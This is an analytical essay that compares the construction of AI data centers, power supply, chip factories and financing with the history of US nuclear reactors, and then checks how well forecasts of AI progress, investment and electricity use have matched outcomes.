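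The comparison with reactors changes greatly depending on whether delays are measured in months or percentages. The reactor figures below are averages for the 75 American reactors in the Energy Information Administration's cost study. The Abilene row uses Crusoe's mid-2026 date for the whole campus. The last row covers the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius. Knuhtsen and colleagues tracked its construction with satellite images.

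| Project | Planned months | Actual months | Months late | Delay as share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors begun 1966–77 | 60 | 116 | 56 | 93% |
| Stargate Abilene, all eight buildings | 25 | 29 | 4 | 16% |
| Colossus 2, to 1 GW | 12 | 15.5 | 3.5 | 29% |
| Nebius New Jersey, first 50 MW | 4 | 10–11 | 6–7 | 150–175% |

The Nebius building overran its schedule by a larger percentage than the average reactor, but it was only about half a year late. Its developer had never built a data center in the United States and had promised to finish one in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues call even the actual construction time very fast. An unrealistically short schedule can make a quick project look worse than a slow one in percentage terms, so the delay in months better shows how long AI developers had to wait.

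If every site opened four months late while planned capacity doubled each year, developers would have about a fifth less capacity at any time than they had planned, but capacity would still double every year. Growth would slow only if delays kept getting longer or companies started fewer projects.

These three well-known projects got built, but some others are doing much worse. Stargate's New Mexico campus was originally supposed to start construction in late 2025 and operate in late 2026. Oracle now promises delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect no power there until 2029 because the site depends on a new gas pipeline that regulators haven't approved. Epoch AI expects the whole campus to be finished in 2028. A 2029 start would put the project more than two years late on a one-year plan, a delay closer to a reactor's.

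## What could slow the growth of computing power for AI?

A lasting fall in the growth rate would matter much more than one site opening a few months late, which has little effect while total capacity keeps doubling. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Its computing power has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

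Growth was even faster in 2023, when sales of computing power rose about sixfold. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

### Longer waits for bigger projects

In September 2025, Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, argued that growth in computing power would soon slow because bigger projects take longer. A thousandfold larger stock of compute would cost about a thousand times as much, and nobody knows how much money it would earn. Investors therefore prefer to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and see what each expansion earns before paying for the next.

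How long they wait depends on the lead time, which is the time from the decision to invest until the new capacity is in use. As a developer grows, it comes to depend on slower kinds of construction:

| What the developer needs | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
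| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Lead times rise from almost nothing to four or five years as investment grows ten-thousandfold, so each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. Investors therefore wait longer at each step for the evidence they need before starting the next, which slows growth. A constant lead time wouldn't have this effect.

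Edelman and Ho thought OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The 2035 date is hard to reproduce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each gives about 2032. The delay comes to 4.5 years only if we count from $30 million, where lead times start to rise. But OpenAI had long since passed that level, and its 2.2-fold growth already reflected any waiting on the way to $15 billion. Starting from $30 million therefore counts some of the delay twice.

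Edelman and Ho also mention, while discussing how they might be wrong, that lead times could rise by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold, which doesn't match the year they use elsewhere. Eight months is what their table gives without the new chip factory, since lead times then rise by two years over three tenfolds. The choice of starting point and rate makes a big difference to the delay:

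| Extra lead time per tenfold | Delay counted from $15 billion | Delay counted from $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 22 months | 54 months |
| 8 months | 15 months | 36 months |
| 4 months | 7 months | 18 months |

For a trillion-dollar cluster, their argument seems to support a delay of one to two years, rather than five.

### What happened in the following year

Spending on compute has since grown faster than Edelman and Ho assumed. In November 2026, Epoch AI put its growth at about threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Annual spending differs from the stock of installed compute, which includes chips from earlier years. The difference matters less for this comparison because Edelman and Ho estimated the stock's growth from spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025.

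OpenAI's data-center capacity also grew quickly, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Some of the difference from 2.2-fold arises because that figure measures dollar value. If performance per dollar improves by 49%, a stock worth 2.2 times as much has over three times the computing power.

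Lead times have been at or below the short end of the range in the table. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene reached 1 GW in 15 to 29 months. However, one year of good results can't refute a forecast about the 2030s.

The assumption that investors wait for results looks even weaker. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus lists about $895 billion of committed spending, nearly all of it for compute, compared with revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. A company that orders this far ahead isn't waiting to see what its last investment earned, so long lead times slow growth less, but they make a wrong guess about demand much more expensive.

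### A larger share of the world's chips

The leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's supply, which can't continue forever. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, their share reaches that level in less than three years.

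After that, the two companies can grow only about as fast as the whole industry. Fourfold growth would then require total investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

Forecasts that extend OpenAI's or Anthropic's recent growth to 2030 are therefore probably too optimistic, even if every data center opens on time. Nuclear power faced a similar limit, since nuclear generation could grow faster than electricity demand only while it was taking sales from coal and oil.

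### Power

Electricity forecasts already imply slower growth in computing power for AI. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency projects that data centers' electricity use will double by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The agency counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). It expects 120 GW of new data-center capacity by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI (O'Sullivan, *Data centers and AI*, 2026).

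If AI sites had 30 GW in 2026 and gained another 90 GW by 2030, their power capacity would double twice in four years, compared with about four times at the recent pace. Computing power would still roughly double every year because chips would keep getting more efficient. But the agency's projections depend on its assumptions, and it badly underestimated the growth of solar power.

Grid connections are the slowest part of bringing a data center online. O'Sullivan reports that a data center takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or a substation takes roughly twice as long. A company that starts both at once could finish the building and then wait two or three more years for electricity.

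Many developers therefore plan to generate their own electricity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), from a campaign group, counts 177 GW of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers. That is more than all the new data-center capacity the International Energy Agency expects worldwide, so much of the planned gas capacity will probably never run. Edelman and Ho note that the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build, though they expect AI companies to take two or three.

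According to Wallstreetcn (2026), the founder of SemiAnalysis doesn't think power is the final limit, because companies can also generate electricity on site with modified aircraft engines and fuel cells. These may be expensive, but electricity is such a small part of the cost of computing that developers can afford to pay much more for it. A utility couldn't work around a late reactor in this way, because the reactor was the thing it was trying to build. Power shortages will probably delay many sites and move others, but they seem unlikely to stop growth for long on their own. But the risk rises with scale. In several large markets, the data centers already announced would need more power than the whole local system uses at its peak.

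### Chip factories and memory

Chips are harder to replace with something else. Only three companies supply most of the world's memory chips, which gives them unusual power over prices, according to Jefferies in *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). AI chips need a fast type of memory that takes about four times as much silicon as the ordinary kind. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis's founder expected production of this memory to take up so much factory capacity that smartphone shipments would halve, Wallstreetcn reports.

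AI developers can outbid phone makers, but they can do so only once. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an online post about training compute, makes the same point about processors. The commenter estimated that AI was using only 5 to 10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the main manufacturer of AI chips, and was growing into the rest. The commenter multiplies three yearly gains:

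- 1.35-fold from better chip designs
- 1.65-fold from making more AI chips
- 1.5-fold from using a larger share of them in one training run

Together these give about 3.3-fold growth. The second gain shrinks when AI has taken over the existing factories, and the third ends when one run uses all the chips. The commenter guesses that in the long run, design will give 1.2-fold growth a year and production 1.3-fold, or about 1.6-fold combined. These are one person's rough numbers, but they help to show which gains can continue.

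New chip factories depend on machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light. ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, produces fewer than 100 a year, and SemiAnalysis's founder thinks their supply could become the final limit on computing power after 2028.

Edelman and Ho estimate that a leading-edge chip factory started at the end of 2026 would open around 2031. Its owner has to guess demand four or five years ahead, much as a utility did when it ordered a reactor. Late parts from specialized suppliers can delay chip factories, as they delayed reactors. Chip manufacturing seems to be the physical limit on AI most like nuclear construction. It is also probably the hardest limit to overcome by spending more, at least for a few years.

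### Permission to build

Local opposition has grown quickly. In July 2026 New York became the first state to halt new data-center construction, for a planned period of one year, and 127 other American jurisdictions have similar moratoriums, according to *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or delayed, about as many as in all of 2025. If the $130 billion includes the chips, it would buy roughly 3.4 GW of capacity at Epoch AI's current figure for the cost per gigawatt.

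Korolov cites a survey in which 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their area, up from 42% a year earlier. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* notes that Gallup also found 71% opposition to AI data centers in March. Electricity bills are the main complaint. New York plans to use its pause to study energy demand and make data centers pay more for electricity or supply their own.

Reactors faced national rules, but when a town bans a data center, the developer often builds it somewhere else, since users don't need to live near the computers. Moratoriums on new projects also take a year or two to affect the amount of compute in use.

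A national restriction would be much more serious, and Korolov reports some federal proposals. Azhar (2026), in *Madness and mayhem*, expects the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections to make data centers more expensive, which would favor the largest companies. Higher costs alone would have a limited effect on growth, because construction is a fairly small part of the yearly cost of computing.

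### Who pays for it

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the construction. Epoch AI finds that their combined investment has been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, has been growing 23%. If those trends continue, investment will exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates this to the second quarter.

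Oracle was already investing more than it brought in, and Amazon was close, but if the trend continued, Microsoft wouldn't reach that point until 2028. The cash Amazon had left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). FactSet (2026) describes all five companies turning to debt, share sales and leases.

They can continue this way for some time because they are very profitable. But if both trends continued for two years after the crossing, outsiders would have to fund nearly half of the investment. American utilities were in a similar position by 1980, and many of them cancelled reactors for lack of money.

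If investment slowed, compute would still grow, but more slowly. Investment growth of 70% a year, combined with a 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, gives about 2.5-fold yearly growth in compute, which matches the growth in chip sales. In the other rows below, the 49% stays the same and only investment growth changes.

| Yearly growth in investment | Yearly growth in new compute | Doubling time |
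|---|---|---|
| 70%, the recent trend | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| 23%, in line with cash flow | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| None | 1.5-fold | 21 months |

Nesov estimates how much a funding limit could slow growth over a longer period. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year and their cost 2.35-fold. On that trend, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable. If funding then stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as chips improve, which Nesov puts at 40% a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years at that rate, or 19 years using the more recent figure of 49% a year for chip improvement.

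Lower chip prices would provide a mostly one-time gain. Nesov estimates that removing chip sellers' profit margins would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

### Suppliers that guarantee their customers

Epoch AI's case study *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) provides the best evidence that money is still available. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centers, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace almost $50 billion of debt financing for the plan.

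About $34.5 billion of it buys Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, owns the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion, if Anthropic stops paying. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%. Its lenders are also repaid last, so the guarantee explains only some of the difference in interest rates.

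The other $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites, with 1.43 GW of power for computing equipment. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the company renting the data centers for Anthropic stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2026 and 2027, since lenders have already committed the money and release it as equipment arrives. But sellers are taking on their customers' risk, as reactor vendors did with the turnkey contracts of the 1960s. Broadcom and Google would lose money if AI revenue fell short of expectations, and they would probably sell fewer chips at the same time.

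The case study also came out before AI shares fell in the autumn. After the midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 index had its worst day since March 2020, according to Azhar. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and political limits on construction.

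Azhar calls this "a flight to quality, not a collapse" and sees the smaller companies that rent out AI chips as the most vulnerable. A fall in share prices doesn't stop a data center that is already financed. A lasting fall would mostly affect projects that companies have yet to finance, and therefore computing power in 2028 and later.

### What if demand falls short?

American reactor orders collapsed largely because electricity use grew by around 3% a year instead of the expected 7 to 8%. The equivalent for AI would be revenue that keeps growing, but much too slowly to justify the computing capacity on order.

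Demand for AI has not weakened yet. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the end of 2025. Azhar puts all AI revenue at $345 billion a year, 4.2 times its level a year earlier. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that in April even record investment wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. But a current shortage is weak evidence about demand in 2030, since electricity planners made their worst forecasts after decades of steady growth.

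Planners expected electricity use to double in just under ten years, but at 3% growth it takes about 23, or 2.4 times as long. AI revenue has been doubling about every six months. If that time stretched by the same factor, revenue would double every 14 months and grow about 1.8-fold a year. That would still be fast by most industries' standards, but after 15 months, someone who had planned for 4.2-fold annual growth would have almost three times as much capacity as they needed. Electricity planners took 25 years to build up an error that large.

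If Anthropic had to pay its $895 billion in commitments evenly over seven years, it would owe $128 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If revenue grew 1.8-fold a year, it would pass that amount in about 13 months, though the company has other costs too. If revenue stopped growing, it would cover only about half of the yearly payment.

You and Bye suggest that whether growth slows depends on how much of it comes from better models and how much from more people using existing ones. Adoption usually slows after a few years. The 2026 surge may have come largely from coding agents passing a threshold of usefulness. Chatbots passed a similar threshold in 2023, and OpenAI's growth then dropped from more than tenfold a year to threefold. Another surge might depend on AI passing another such threshold.

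AI revenue pays for compute, compute helps to produce better models, and better models bring in revenue, so a disappointment at any point can reduce all three. In this respect, demand for AI is less stable than demand for electricity, because a utility's decision to cancel a reactor didn't lead households to use less power.

But AI companies should notice a shortfall sooner than utilities did. Utilities took most of a decade to lower their forecasts, while AI developers see their sales every day and can cut the following year's chip orders, except for chips they have already promised to buy or lease. Growth of 1.8-fold a year is about 16% a quarter. Azhar put the whole AI industry's growth at 43% in autumn 2026, and Anthropic's had just fallen from 147% to 45%.

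## Have forecasts about AI been too early or too late?

In 2010 an AI researcher could do leading work on an ordinary computer, but a leading model now needs data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars. If dependence on hardware makes forecasters over-optimistic, they should have increasingly expected AI abilities to arrive sooner than they did over that period. Forecasts of investment and electricity use need separate scores, because a forecaster can overestimate AI's progress while underestimating how much companies will spend on it.

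### Chess champions and driverless cars

Some of the most over-optimistic AI forecasts date from a time when AI needed very little hardware. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had just helped to write one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Although the computers of the 1960s were far too slow for either, the forecasts failed because Simon underestimated how hard the problems were, not because hardware was built late.

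Simon wasn't typical. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which reviews earlier surveys, reports that most respondents to a 1973 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie expected human-level machine intelligence to take at least 50 years. They were right that it wouldn't arrive before 2023. People still quote Simon but have mostly forgotten Michie's survey, so the field looks more over-optimistic than it was.

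The best-known recent forecasts that proved too early were about driverless cars. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service in 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

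Both companies were announcing plans for their own products, so these statements are closer to targets than to forecasts. They were also about adoption, which took longer than developing the technology. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, at about the promised time, but expanding to other cities took far longer.

Experts still expect fast growth. The median forecast from a panel run by the institute was 7.3% of trips in 2027, about 27 times the 2024 share, which means tripling every year. Dan Mayland, the forecaster interviewed, expects the share to double every year, reaching 2.2%. He thinks the other panelists gave too little weight to regulation and other real-world obstacles. Obstacles of this kind made the earlier promises fail, but nobody can check either forecast yet.

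### The same survey, six years apart

In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Levermore (2023) checked their answers six and a half years later. He estimated that the researchers had expected AI to reach about nine of the milestones by then, and judged that it had reached ten.

He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if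 they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. So their dates showed no large bias towards being too early or too late.

The errors balanced out because progress was faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in robotics and games. They had expected AI to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2022, but Levermore counted neither as done.

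Researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 did much worse. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts nine milestones that AI had reached by early 2023, all earlier than the 2022 group predicted. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Some of the others had been reached before the survey. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 group expected this in 2027.

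The count of nine forecasts too late and none too early is partly a result of when it was made. The earliest date the 2022 group gave for any of the 32 milestones was 2024, so none of their forecasts could have proved too early by 2023. The size of the errors is better evidence, because well-calibrated forecasters should rarely be that surprised eight times out of nine. But one new kind of system caused most of those surprises, so they amount to fewer than eight separate mistakes.

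Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than estimating a date. If everyone had given the same number of years in both surveys, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The typical milestone moved three years, about halfway between that and no change. For something that happens in 2023, a forecast of "about six years" is about one year too early if made in 2016 and about five years too late if made in 2022.

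The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The 2016 group forecast 2066 as the year AI would prove theorems worthy of the top journals, and the 2022 group forecast 2037. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). The milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems, so a strict judge might say it has not been met. But unless that part takes another decade, even the 2022 forecast was much too late.

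It is much too early to score the surveys' best-known question, which asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also produced 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey. But in 2016, researchers who were asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, gave 2138. Because this change of wording moved the answer by 77 years, it is hard to detect a bias of a few years in either direction.

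### One tournament, opposite errors

The fairest test of whether energy and hardware pose special problems for forecasters would have the same people forecast AI and heavy industry at the same time. A 2022 tournament did roughly that with 169 people, some of them specialists and some "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. By late 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the predictions.

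The first four rows show the probability each group gave to what happened. The last two show median forecasts for 2024.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher score than expected |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | Higher score than expected |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher score than expected |
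| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The forecasters underestimated AI and overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture. They overestimated air capture by a factor of 32 to 60. General optimism about technology can't explain both errors. Capital intensity alone can't explain them either, because AI was already very expensive by 2022.

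But the AI questions were about test scores, which one developer can achieve with one good model. The hydrogen and air-capture questions were about cost and the amount built, which nuclear forecasts also got wrong. The tournament is therefore stronger evidence that forecasts of ability differ from forecasts of construction than that AI is free of construction problems. The sample is also small, with only four AI results, all of which depended on the same wave of language models.

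Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, and even the median forecast didn't clearly beat it. The forecasters who did best on the short-run questions held no distinctive views about long-run risks, so short-run accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-run views to trust.

### How fast is reality going compared with AI 2027?

The clearest recent case of forecasts that expected AI to advance faster than it did is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The group included many numbers so that people could check them later.

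The AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change the scenario puts ten months away would take about 15 months. In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, which would shorten the wait to between 11 and 14 months. The group also dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions from the new score, which may explain some of the increase.

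The scenario's specific errors matter more here than its average pace. AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. The group also overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research, partly because it had set the starting point too high. Its compute predictions were more accurate, with growth mostly on pace. Compute accounted for seven of the 15 predictions, and counting every prediction equally raised the average pace from about 65% to 75%.

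So AI 2027 was too early, but not because data centers were late. The largest single training run may be an exception. The group's best guess was that by early 2026 no leading company had done a run much bigger than the one behind GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though companies reveal too little for anyone to be sure. If that is right, AI kept up most of the predicted pace of improvement without the bigger runs.

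The scenario also has events happening earlier than some of its authors expected. Eli Lifland's median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, while the scenario has one in March 2027. The authors also grade their own predictions, which could bias the result, although their spreadsheet is public and the grade is unfavorable.

Their timelines have since lengthened, during 2025, and then shortened. Over the first three months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

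A separate survey asked a wider group to predict AI progress in 2025. Its median forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The forecasters' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, far earlier than most researchers expect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says the survey tracks something like an "AI 2027 worldview", so its results don't show how typical experts would have done.

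More typical experts have been too cautious. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey had closed. The same experts expected AI to reach a time horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the time horizon doubles every four to four and a half months, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in April, AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2026.

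### A proof that came nine years early

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, was 2035. Häggström reports that in October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

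The Metaculus figure exaggerates the error a little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many users don't keep their forecasts updated, so the 2035 estimate included some old opinions. As recently as July, the estimate had been in the 2040s. But he doubts that fresh forecasts would have been anywhere near 2026.

The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In late summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the seven or help substantially. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, according to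 Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026).

Neither problem counts as solved yet under the panel's rules, though. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, and it took over seven years to award its only prize so far. Mayland took this delay into account and gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030. The experts' low figure for 2027 may therefore turn out to be right for reasons unrelated to AI. Many of them mentioned the waiting period, while others wrongly argued that the problems needed creative leaps beyond current AI.

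Many of the doubters ignored one quite accurate forecast or dismissed it as company talk. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it about two months after the year and a half ended. Executives have an interest in sounding optimistic, as the robotaxi promises showed, but they also see unreleased work that outside experts can't.

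These mathematical results are hand-picked examples. People remember the problem that was solved nine years earlier than predicted, but nobody has collected every dated prediction about AI and mathematics to see how many results came later than predicted.

### Analysts expected less spending

Forecasts of investment have been too low. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, stock analysts' average estimate implied that the largest cloud companies would increase capital spending by about 20% that year, but they increased it by more than 50% each time (Goldman Sachs, 2025, *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026*). Their spending more than doubled over the two years, whereas 20% annual growth would have raised it by 44%.

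Sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year, so most of the extra money bought more compute, whereas higher spending on reactors reflected higher costs. The growth in compute is the opposite of what the second link in the nuclear argument requires, at least over two years. Company announcements, however, have tended to be too early, as the late data centers show.

Revenue forecasts are more mixed. The 2025 survey underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about a factor of two. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would earn $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 and $55 billion in 2026. OpenAI reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, and Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of $68 billion by the third quarter of 2026. In contrast, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a widely read 2024 essay predicting human-level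 AI by 2027, found revenue well below the essay's rough figure of $100 billion a year. The most generous estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $105 billion, so if the essay meant the whole industry, its forecast was at worst a few months early.

### Computing's electricity, overestimated and then underestimated

The record of electricity forecasts is longer and starts with a large overestimate. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in the *Forbes* article *Dig more coal: the PCs are coming* that half of the US electric grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. They relied on an estimate by Mills that the internet already used 8% of the country's electricity. Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked each component of that estimate and found the total about eight times too high, mainly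 because Mills had assumed that equipment drew far more power than it did.

Official forecasters made a milder version of the same mistake a few years later. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that data centers' electricity use would nearly double in five years if trends continued. Koomey later found that it had grown by only about 36% between 2005 and 2010, because a recession and more efficient servers had slowed growth.

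Forecasters then came to expect flat demand. In 2016 the Berkeley laboratory expected American data centers to use 73 billion kilowatt-hours in 2020, barely more than in 2014. Its 2024 report puts their use at 76 billion in 2018, close to that forecast, but at 176 billion in 2023. Grid planners were surprised too. The consultancy Grid Strategies found that their five-year forecast of growth in US peak demand rose from 23 GW in 2022 to 128 GW in 2024, although new factories account for some of that increase.

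Some of the newer forecasts already look too high. In January 2024 the International Energy Agency said data centers and cryptocurrency mining together could use more than 1,000 billion kilowatt-hours worldwide in 2026. In April 2025 it estimated that data centers alone used 415 billion in 2024. At the 15% annual growth in its Base Case, they would use about 550 billion in 2026. For the total to reach 1,000 billion, cryptocurrency mining would have to use the other 450 billion, about four times its estimated use in 2022. The 1,000 billion figure was the top of a range, so it wasn't exactly a forecast, but newspapers quoted it widely.

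LEAP's experts expect AI to use 4% of US electricity in 2027 and 7% in 2030. The 99 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks would use about 111 billion kilowatt-hours a year if they ran at the average load in Epoch's cost model, equal to between 2% and 3% of US consumption. Some of those sites are abroad, and many smaller ones aren't counted. The 2027 forecast looks roughly right so far, though it may be a little low if construction continues at this speed.

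Each of these errors came from assuming that recent trends would continue. Forecasters predicted more growth after the growth of the 1990s, and little or none after the flat years. The nuclear planners made the same mistake with electricity demand, on a much larger scale.

### Did the errors become more optimistic?

If capital intensity biased forecasts of AI's abilities toward early dates, the bias should grow down this table.

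| Forecast made | Who made it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–65 | Simon | Decades too early |
| 1973 | Michie's respondents | About right |
| 2016 | AI researchers, 32 milestones | Balanced |
| 2022 | AI researchers, same milestones | Too late |
| 2022 | Forecasting tournament | Too late |
| 2025 | AI 2027 | Somewhat too early |
| 2025 | One-year survey, benchmarks | About right |
| 2026 | Expert panel, time horizon | Probably too late |

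AI forecasts have not become more over-optimistic as costs have risen. The worst case of over-optimism comes from the period when costs were lowest, and forecasts became too cautious between 2016 and 2022, while the cost of leading models was climbing. The two 2025 rows come mostly from people who already expected very fast progress, so they are weak evidence of a turn toward optimism. The difference between them and the 2022 surveys reflects who was forecasting as well as changes in the technology.

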